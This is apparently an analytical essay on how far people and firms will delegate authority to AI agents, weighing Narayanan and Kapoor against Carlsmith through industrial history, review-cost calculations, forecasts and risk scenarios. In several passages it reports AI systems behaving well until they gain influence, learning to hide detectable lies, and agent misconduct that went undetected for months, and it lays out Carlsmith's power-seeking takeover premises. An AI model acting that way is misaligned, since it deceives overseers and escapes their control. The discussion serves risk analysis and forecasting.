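- Where a company could profit by leaving others to bear the harm, regulators can make it pay.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it manage a factory. They consider this a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, so they expect organisations to reject an AI with catastrophic flaws before it gains authority.

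Carlsmith grants much of this. He writes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than constant crashes. Likewise, if developers can't teach a cleaning robot not to hurt the cat, the robot probably won't sell. Accidents are also expensive for the manufacturer. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, cost the company roughly $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

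He then gives several reasons why people might still deploy a dangerous system. The failure may be hidden, the harm may fall on someone else, competition may pressure people to move quickly, or the least cautious of many companies may make the decision.

### What a good record can hide

The 737 MAX also shows how a dangerous product can reach customers in one of the world's most safety-conscious industries. Boeing designed it in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Neither passengers nor airlines could see the fault, so people boarded the planes that crashed. US regulators let the model keep flying after the first crash and grounded it only after the second.

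In another example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly. It also counts against their claim that systems must be shown to work before they are adopted, because it had passed the company's tests and hospitals were already using it when it missed those cases.

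An AI system that pursues its own aims could make test results even less informative. Carlsmith points out that if such a system understood that good behaviour would earn it more influence, it would have a reason to behave well until it had that influence. Penalties might not help, because punishing a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies developers can detect. A clean record would then be weak evidence that a system is safe, and a more capable system could produce a cleaner record without being any safer.

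Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to look for deceit, and adding safeguards outside the model, such as financial controls. They are right that nobody has to rely on the model's behaviour alone. But these methods have to work before the model gains authority over anything important, and in 2026 OpenAI failed to discover some of its own agents' misconduct for months, even though it had strong reasons to look for it.

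Gradual trust therefore works well against mistakes that are frequent, visible and similar in small and large tasks. An agent that misreads large invoices will misread small ones too. Gradual trust works badly against faults that appear only when the stakes are high, whether because the situation is new or because the system has been waiting for the opportunity.

### Losses that fall on others

A company can sensibly take a risk that is bad for society if other people bear most of the harm. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where each emitter gets the benefit and everyone shares the damage. He acknowledges that AI differs in one important way, because a large enough disaster would also hurt the people who caused it, perhaps immediately. But any single decision to release a system may add so little to the total risk that its maker hardly notices it.

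The number of decision-makers matters as well. Suppose that ten companies have each built an agent that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its agent is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

The most mistaken company decides the outcome, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win the auction. Carlsmith recognises that the companies' judgements may not be independent. If all ten relied on the same outside test, the chance of any release would fall to 10%, but all ten would make the same mistake if the test were faulty.

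This argument is strongest when one release could harm everyone. It has little bearing on an ordinary business. If a bank trusts an agent too much and makes bad loans, it loses mainly its own money, and other banks can learn from its mistake.

Usefulness makes each of these problems worse. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees would seize power given a good opportunity, but they could also design vaccines and win elections for whoever employed them. He thinks even people who knew the danger would find it hard to leave the chimpanzees in their cages during a pandemic.

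### Safety races in older industries

Both arguments include claims about how companies behave under competition, which we can test against industrial history. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to cut safety have been extremely common, and list US garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples. In their view, companies raced because they could leave workers and customers to bear the harm, and the races ended once regulation made companies bear the consequences. The table also includes the drug industry, which Carlsmith cites as having strong competition but no such race, and social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor offer as a case that went badly.

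| Industry | Who bore most of the harm | Could they trace it to the product or company? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | Passengers and crew | Yes | Boiler inspections and licensed engineers, from 1852 |
| Garment factories in New York | Workers | Yes, after a fire | Fire and building laws, after 1911 |
| US meatpacking | Workers and consumers | Rarely | Federal inspection, from 1906 |
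| Airlines | Passengers and the airline | Yes | Regulation, with strong support from customers' fear of crashes |
| Medicines | Patients | Often only through large trials | Trials before sale, and liability |
| Social media | Users and the wider public | Researchers still disagree | Little so far |

Passengers accepted the danger of steamboats because the alternatives were slow and expensive. Boilers began exploding in the 1810s, and newspapers reported the deaths, but people kept buying tickets. Running boats with badly controlled machinery stayed profitable for more than 30 years. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852.

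New York's garment factories show that a danger can persist when the people who face it have little power to refuse. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle factory killed 146 workers, many of them trapped behind a locked door. The owners had saved money on safety, and the workers had taken the risk because they needed the wages. After the fire, the state passed a series of strict laws.

Aviation fits the argument for restraint much better. Crashes scared away customers that early airlines needed, and leading aviation companies supported the federal regulation that Congress passed in 1926. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when airlines and manufacturers introduced AI, regulators held it to existing safety standards. Waymo's success and Cruise's failure also fit the argument, because a regulator could trace a serious injury to one company and suspend its permits.

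These cases support the claim that carelessness becomes unprofitable when someone can trace the harm to a company and make that company pay for it, but not the unconditional claim that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense. Holding companies accountable took decades and many deaths in the older industries. Apart from social media, Narayanan and Kapoor also selected cases in which regulation eventually worked, so their list can't show how often regulation fails.

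Social media lacked that condition. Recommendation algorithms are a form of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to use them more heavily. But it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a teenager's depression, so neither customers nor courts punished the companies much. AI agents will probably cause some harms that leave a clear record, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, and others that may leave none, such as a gradual decline in the quality of a company's hiring decisions.

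Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to countries, saying that governments have little reason to compete by tolerating accidents because accidents do most of their damage at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build nuclear power plants. Agents connected to the internet fit this pattern less well than reactors do, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed.

### When reviewing an action pays

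A simple calculation brings the two arguments together. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of reviewing one action. Review pays if

*e × d × L > c*

Suppose an agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review costs $0.50, or about a minute of an employee's time. Review is then worth the money only for actions where an error would cost more than $1,000. If the agent improves to one error in 10,000 actions, the threshold rises to $10,000.

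Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the loss and its customers bear the rest. It will count a $10,000 loss as $1,000, so it will start reviewing actions only when the total possible loss is ten times larger than before. With the better agent, it will leave actions unreviewed until they could cause $100,000 of harm. The table gives the most a company should pay to have one action reviewed.

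| Action | Total loss if wrong | One error in 1,000 | One error in 10,000 | One error in 10,000, company bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | $40 | 2 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.02 cents |
| Pay a supplier | $5,000 | $2.50 | 25 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Delete a set of customer records | $100,000 | $50 | $5 | 50 cents |
| Sign a major contract | $2 million | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |

No company would pay someone to check each refund. Supplier payments are worth checking at first, but not once the agent has improved. The contract is worth reviewing in every column, and in the early stages it is worth much more than a minute of review.

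Competition favors the same choice as this calculation when companies bear their own losses. If two rival firms each make a million supplier payments a year with the weaker agent, reviewing them all costs each firm $500,000 and prevents $2.5 million in losses. A firm that skips review ends the year $2 million worse off, so its rival has no reason to copy it. If each firm bears only a tenth of its losses, however, competition rewards the careless firm, as it did with steamboats. Skipping review saves that firm $500,000 and costs it an extra $250,000 in losses, which leaves it $250,000 ahead while other people lose $2.25 million.

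The calculation predicts that companies will give agents wide authority over routine actions and narrow authority over high-stakes ones. In EY's survey, fewer organisations let agents act as the stakes rose, which fits this prediction well. Other factors, such as law and habit, could produce the same pattern, but a general fear of AI would not explain why companies were so willing to delegate the smaller tasks.

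The prediction also changes over time. If an agent made one error in a million actions, review would be worth its cost only when more than $1 million was at stake. Today's approval rules for large payments could therefore disappear without anyone becoming less careful, leaving the agent with broad authority.

Several things could make the real boundary different from the calculated one:

- Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the errors. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for disguised dangerous commands, reviewing the weaker agent would pay only above about $3,700. Poor reviewers thus give companies a reason to delegate more, or to find a better check.
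- Many small errors may have the same cause. Checking each $40 refund is a waste of money, but a fault that affects 100,000 refunds costs $4 million. A daily spending limit would protect the company for almost nothing, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that useful control does not have to mean approving each action.
- A company can't lose more than it has. If an agent belonging to a firm worth $10 million could do $1 billion of damage, the firm would bear at most 1% of the loss. Society should pay up to $500,000 to have the weaker agent's action reviewed, but the firm would save only $5,000 by doing so.
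- The error rate may depend on the stakes. A company that measured one error in 1,000 on refunds might assume the same rate for contracts. If the true rate for contracts were one in 50, it should review anything above $50. A misaligned agent that waited for a valuable opportunity would create exactly this gap.

The last two are the most worrying for catastrophic risk, because they weaken caution where the possible harm is greatest. Liability rules can't fully correct the third, since a bankrupt firm cannot pay. A regulator could require insurance or an independent review before allowing the agent to act.

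### Decisions that cannot wait

The calculation also assumes that waiting for a reviewer costs only the reviewer's time. In war it can cost much more. If *D* is the expected loss from the delay, review pays only when

*e × d × L > c + D*

Suppose a missile is approaching a warship, and 20 seconds of human review would raise the chance of a hit by five percentage points. If a hit would cost the equivalent of $2 billion, the delay costs $100 million on average. If the ship's defensive gun shoots the wrong target once in 1,000 times without review, at a cost of $500 million, a reviewer who catches half of these errors saves only $250,000 on average. Navies already have close-range guns that can fire without approval for each target. The consequences of a mistake are grave, but the guns' authority is narrow because they can only shoot at nearby threats.

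Military pressure can also weaken supervision of slower decisions. Gwern points to the US drone programme, which grew so fast that the Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its aircraft. He saw signs that the remaining human control was turning into rubber-stamping.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, partly because much of the relevant information is secret. Their case for restraint therefore does not cover a setting where Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of the strongest pressure. A country at war fears its enemy more than the consequences of an accident, which for a company may include action by a regulator.

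Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments could think about AI in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control over automated AI research if they believed they would otherwise fall behind a rival. By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Drexler expects leaders to keep slow, strategic decisions for themselves. Launching such a research programme would be one of those decisions, so human control over strategy would not be enough to prevent it.

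## How to forecast delegation, and how past forecasts have fared

Most published AI forecasts are about capability, such as what tasks a model will be able to do by a given date. A forecast of delegation also has to estimate who will use the model, for what, and with how much authority. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software has since matched radiologists on some narrow tests, but hospitals still employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks prominent predictions, lists Hinton's as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). An article in the site's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed the job without eliminating it.

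### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the 50% time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays experts to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the experts' times.

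The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for a year, the longest horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

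The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats the time people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that multiplying task length by the same amount does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

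A 50% success rate is also far below what most people would want before they stopped checking. METR's curve has the form

*success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)*

where *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is 27 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or 5.4 hours. The same curve then puts the 99% horizon at about eight minutes. This is an illustration of the formula, since METR does not publish 99% horizons. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

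Users can get more reliable work from an agent than the curve suggests if they know which tasks it is good at. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the tasks at which the agent always succeeds could give it authority over those alone.

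Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But the research group Epoch AI also tried six leading models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Some apparent reluctance to delegate may therefore be an accurate judgement of how well agents do the job.

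### Deployment overhang

The deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy users give them. To illustrate it, Anthropic compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest Claude Code turns. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes.

METR measures how long a skilled person would need for a task, while Anthropic measures how long Claude ran, so the difference of more than four hours between their figures doesn't show how much autonomy users leave unused. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If Claude works eight times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of running time covers 5.6 hours of human work, and the gap disappears. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences and nobody to interrupt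 the agent.

To measure the overhang, a researcher would need to express what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do in the same unit. Take 100 kinds of action in a company's accounts department. Suppose an agent can do 60 of them within the error rate the company accepts, and the company lets it do 25 without approval. If all 25 are among the 60, the overhang is 35. If five of them are not, the overhang is 40, and the company has also given the agent five permissions it should not have. An average would hide the fact that a company can be too cautious about some actions and too trusting about others.

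The size of the overhang matters for forecasting because it limits how fast authority could grow without better models. If the overhang is large, users could give agents much more authority next month by changing a setting. Otherwise, users would have to wait for more reliable agents or give them more authority where it is not safe.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often forecast the spread of a new product with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Some people adopt a product independently, and others imitate those who already have it. Let *F(t)* be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*. The share of the remaining ones who adopt at that time is

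*p + qF(t)*

where *p* measures independent uptake and *q* measures imitation. Typical values for past products are 0.03 and 0.38 a year. At launch, the remaining adopters therefore buy at a rate of 3% a year. Once half of the eventual adopters have the product, the rest buy at a rate of 22% a year. New adoptions per year peak at

*ln(q/p) / (p + q) ≈ 6.2 years*

by which time about 46% of eventual adopters have the product.

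The model gives the timing of adoption but not how many people will eventually adopt. *F* is a share of those eventual adopters, and the forecaster has to supply their number. The disagreement about AI agents is over that number.

Early sales may not settle the disagreement. Suppose a company sells a wallet that lets agents spend money without approval. One analyst expects 10 million eventual users and sets *p* at 0.03, while another expects 100 million and sets *p* at 0.003. Both set *q* at 0.38. The table gives the total number of users each analyst predicts.

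| Years after launch | If 10 million will eventually adopt | If 100 million will eventually adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 million | 0.36 million |
| 2 | 0.85 million | 0.89 million |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 10 | 8.1 million | 26 million |

For three years, ordinary noise in the sales figures could hide the difference between the analysts' predictions, so Stripe's first months of agent orders are compatible with either a niche product or a mass market.

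The typical values of *p* and *q* also come from a favourable reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar. Researchers can fit the curve only to products that sold long enough to leave a record, a selection problem like the one with famous refusals. In its basic form, the model also leaves out people who stop using a product, as most users of ChatGPT Agent did, and companies that change a default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode standard for many Claude Code users.

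Above all, the model treats adoption as a single step. Someone who lets an agent draft emails and someone who lets it pay bills each count as one adopter. A forecaster could fit a separate curve to each permission, but would then need to estimate how many people will eventually grant each one.

### A staged forecast

Another approach is to estimate each step towards delegation separately. Take the chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI agent will be paying a typical mid-sized company's suppliers without a person approving each payment. The numbers below only illustrate the method:

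- Capable: agents can do the job reliably enough (0.9).
- Offered: if they can, a vendor sells such an agent on terms the company could accept (0.8).
- Adopted: if a vendor does, the company uses it (0.6).
- Approval removed: if the company uses it, it stops approving each payment (0.3).

The chance of all four is

*0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13*

A forecaster who was 90% sure about capability should therefore be only 13% sure about delegation. Certainty about capability would raise the result only to 14%, while doubling the last number would raise it to 26%. In practice, a more capable agent would probably raise the later numbers too, since companies have more reason to buy and trust an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

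Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened, as in the list. But people often estimate each stage in isolation, and then correlation between the stages can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, agents prove dependable, and the four probabilities are 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.55. In the other, agents keep making strange mistakes, and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which multiply to 13%. The chance of passing every stage is 47% in the first future and less than 1% in the second, so the overall chance is 24%, nearly double that product.

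Correlation can also lower the result. Large companies can best afford to set up agents but may face stricter auditors. Suppose half of all companies are large, and 90% of these adopt the agent, but only 10% of those adopters remove approval. Among small companies, 30% adopt it, and half of those remove approval. The averages across the two groups are again 0.6 and 0.3, but the overall chance falls to 12%.

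The method can also produce estimates that are too low. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages, because people hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four numbers above would raise the result from 13% to 25%. Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. For example, a vendor could remove the approval step in an update, or a busy employee could give an agent the company's banking password.

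### Predictions about agents at work

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. That seems right for most companies, but programming is harder to judge. Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Altman didn't say how many workplaces would have to change, so anyone grading the prediction has to choose a threshold.

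Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more specific prediction in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks that as missed too. Claude did write more than 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions in September 2026, but that was a year after the deadline and at a single company. The delay fits a rule of thumb in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that events AI company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

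Even a company with money, engineers and its own models can misjudge how quickly agents will replace people. Meta planned to reorganise around AI and cut some teams by 60%, then dropped the plan. According to AI Forecast Ledger's summary, an internal report seen by Ars Technica described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

The research firm Gartner made three predictions in 2025 that concern different stages of delegation:

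- By the end of 2026, 40% of business applications will include agents designed for particular tasks, up from less than 5% in 2025. This is a forecast of what vendors will offer. A payroll program with an agent would count even if every customer left the agent switched off.
- By the end of 2027, companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. This could come true while delegation grows. A company that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six more agents than before.
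- By 2028, agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024. This is the closest of the three to a forecast of authority, but nobody has an agreed way to count decisions. If an agent sorts 150 emails while employees make 850 other decisions, it has already reached 15%, although it may have no authority over anything important.

None of these deadlines has passed yet, and only the last prediction concerns what agents may do without approval.

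### The adoption steps in "AI 2027"

The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that ends in catastrophe in one of its two versions. They later stressed that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the scenario, agents are marketed as personal assistants in mid-2025. They ask users to confirm purchases and struggle to gain widespread use, while specialised coding agents begin to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, judged the passage on personal assistants correct and the one on coding agents fairly accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They were grading their own work, but the fall in ChatGPT Agent's use supports their verdict on personal assistants.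 The prediction that agents would ask users to confirm purchases was a rare correct one about authority, and Meta's Muse agent still asked for confirmation in the autumn of 2026.

In the scenario, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026, and people who can manage teams of agents earn high pay. A Stanford study from August 2026, listed by AI Forecast Ledger, found that entry-level employment was down 19% in fields affected by AI. This decline is in the direction the scenario describes, but it does not show that agents are doing the work or that anyone has stopped checking it.

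The numerical predictions have a more mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would take two years and eight months. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed. But revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the leading AI company bringing in revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion. Spending on AI can therefore exceed a forecast even when capabilities fall behind it, so forecasters cannot predict adoption just by adding a fixed delay to a capability forecast.

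### Where forecasters have erred

Forecasters outside the AI companies have mostly underestimated capability. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The forecast already looked much too cautious in March, when METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks.

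Forecasts of use were also slightly low. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But most correctly expected no large effect on total employment or economic output by now.

Most of the predictions that proved too fast were claims by company leaders that AI would take over whole jobs or most of a kind of work. These examples are too few and too famous to give an error rate, but they show that someone can underestimate what models will be able to do and still overestimate how soon they will replace people. Evidence that forecasters have underestimated capability is therefore not evidence that they underestimate how soon people will delegate.

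Expert forecasts from 2026 did little to close this gap. Lee (2026) compares several of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, was surveyed in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining the term.

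LEAP's definition includes price, which affects adoption, but no condition about permission. AGI as LEAP defines it could exist for years while companies still approved everything it did, and companies could give broad authority to much weaker systems long before 2050.

Even with a clear question, grading forecasts involves judgement. The State of AI Report judged two of its ten previous predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, so its success rate was 20% or 70% depending on whether partial successes count. A panel could reduce this problem by asking about one specific permission, such as whether, by the end of 2028, at least a quarter of US companies with more than 1,000 employees will let an AI agent make payments above $1,000 without individual approval. Grading the forecast would require surveying the companies with the same question.

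### Indicators of authority

Figures on how much people use agents are much easier to find than figures on how much authority agents have. Another study by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Both numbers could rise even if users went back to approving every command. The indicators in the table would be more useful for tracking delegation.

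| Indicator | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Share of irreversible actions that no person approved | Whether authority extends to mistakes nobody can undo |
| Largest payment an agent can make without approval | How big a loss people are prepared to risk |
| Share of permissions with no end date | Whether authority lasts beyond the task |
| Share of users who changed the approval setting themselves | Whether people chose to give more authority or kept a default |
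| How often reviewers reject an action, and how long they take | Whether approval gives people effective control |
| Share of permissions that users withdraw after a failure | Whether people take authority back |
| Share of the work that staff could still do without the agent | Whether authority is becoming hard to withdraw |

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closest to the first of these. In its sample, 0.8% of actions were irreversible and 27% showed no sign of human involvement. Multiplying these shares suggests that about 0.2% of actions, or some 2,200, were both. This estimate assumes that people watch all actions equally closely, but they probably watch irreversible ones more closely. Anthropic could answer the question directly by publishing how many actions were both.

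Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while installing bug fixes in live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. If the autonomy score for installing bug fixes rose towards 8 over the next year and the risk score stayed the same, that would be good evidence that people were giving agents more authority over consequential work.

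These scores don't show how long a customer's agent acts alone, because Anthropic often cannot tell which actions belong to the same task. They also don't show whether the customer's staff review the work later, which Anthropic cannot see. A survey could ask the organisations that use agents about both. It would need to question the same organisations each year, so that a change in the answers did not just reflect a change in who replied.

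## Which AI risk scenarios depend on wide delegation

Public reluctance to give AI agents authority can prevent a catastrophe only if the catastrophe needs the public's permission at some point. Some scenarios need millions of people and companies to delegate. Others need one laboratory, one government or one terrorist. Let *R* be the total probability of an AI catastrophe, *s* the share of it that comes from scenarios needing wide delegation, and *r* the fraction by which reluctance cuts the chance of those scenarios. The total then falls to

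*R(1 − sr)*

Suppose someone puts total AI risk at 10%, then learns that reluctance to delegate will halve the chance of every scenario that needs wide delegation. Their total falls to 6% if those scenarios make up 80% of the risk, but only to 9.5% if they make up 10% of it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith offers the clearest numbers to test. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He estimates the probability that each of six claims will be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

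| Claim | Credence | How it already allows for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | It doesn't |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | It doesn't; the doubt is about whether they are useful |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Backlash, regulation and liability make doubtful systems less attractive |
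| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may respond to earlier, smaller failures |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | The damage may finally prompt an effective response |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | It doesn't |

Multiplying the credences gives

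*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051*

or about 5%. Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith has ignored people's distrust of AI and halves the incentives premise from 80% to 40%. The result is 2.6%.

That correction is hard to justify as an allowance for distrust. In his introduction, Carlsmith mentions incentives to "build and deploy" these systems, but in the section with the probabilities he mentions only building them. A company can have a strong incentive to build something most people distrust, as Waymo did. The third, fourth and fifth claims also allow for caution. A reader who halved all four middle credences because of the same public distrust would get 0.3%, but would have counted one obstacle four times, in addition to Carlsmith's own allowance.

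Weak incentives would not remove the danger either. In an appendix, Carlsmith leaves out the incentives premise and lowers the credence for the third claim from 40% to 35%. Those figures imply a 15% chance that the third claim holds even when incentives are weak, because

*0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35*

If strong incentives were only 40% likely, the 35% would fall to 25%. In the appendix, the chance of catastrophe after that point is 20%, so the total would fall from 4.6% to 3.3%, a cut of about 29%. This probably overstates the remaining risk, since weak incentives should make the later steps less likely too. On Carlsmith's numbers, then, halving the chance of strong incentives cuts the risk by between 29% and 50%.

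In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the separate premises. The same test, halving one factor, would leave more than 5%, which is as high as his original figure. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so doubt about delegation is only one of several large uncertainties. He would also add a percentage point or two for cases outside the premises, such as a developer who deploys a dangerous system by accident or builds one out of scientific curiosity.

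Carlsmith's scenario requires only enough deployment for misbehaving systems to do about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, which could happen even if most people don't delegate to AI agents. He expects the less responsible companies and governments to deploy such systems first.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI rebelling, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot function without people, and that AI could remove this dependence.

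Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what workers want because workers have money to spend. If companies replace workers with AI, workers lose that income, and more of the economy serves the owners of AI or the AI systems' own operations. People might still grow richer for a time while their share of economic power shrinks. In the extreme case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy. The process could start before AI can do a particular job, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless.

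Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that badly harmed the community holding it tended to disappear when that community failed. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could sustain such beliefs without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave the same way.

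Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same could be true of a state funded by taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to propose, draft and explain laws.

People might try to use one of these systems to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them.

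This scenario relies more heavily on wide delegation than any other discussed here. Companies, consumers and officials in most large economies would have to hand over work to AI agents for years. But much of that could happen without any agent receiving broad authority. For example, an insurer that pays 1,000 claims clerks $50,000 each could have AI agents prepare the claims and keep 50 clerks to approve every decision. A person would still sign off each claim, but the wage bill would fall by 95%, from $50 million to $2.5 million. The approval rights that people want to keep would therefore do little to protect their wages. These rights matter more in government, where an official or soldier whose agreement is required can still refuse an order.

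### Whether firms, voters or the law could hold out

Firms seem the least likely to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that don't. A company that bears its own losses does gain from checking costly decisions, but checking becomes less valuable as agents improve, and no company has much reason to protect wages in general. The insurer keeps the $47.5 million it saves, while other businesses bear almost all of the loss when its former clerks spend less.

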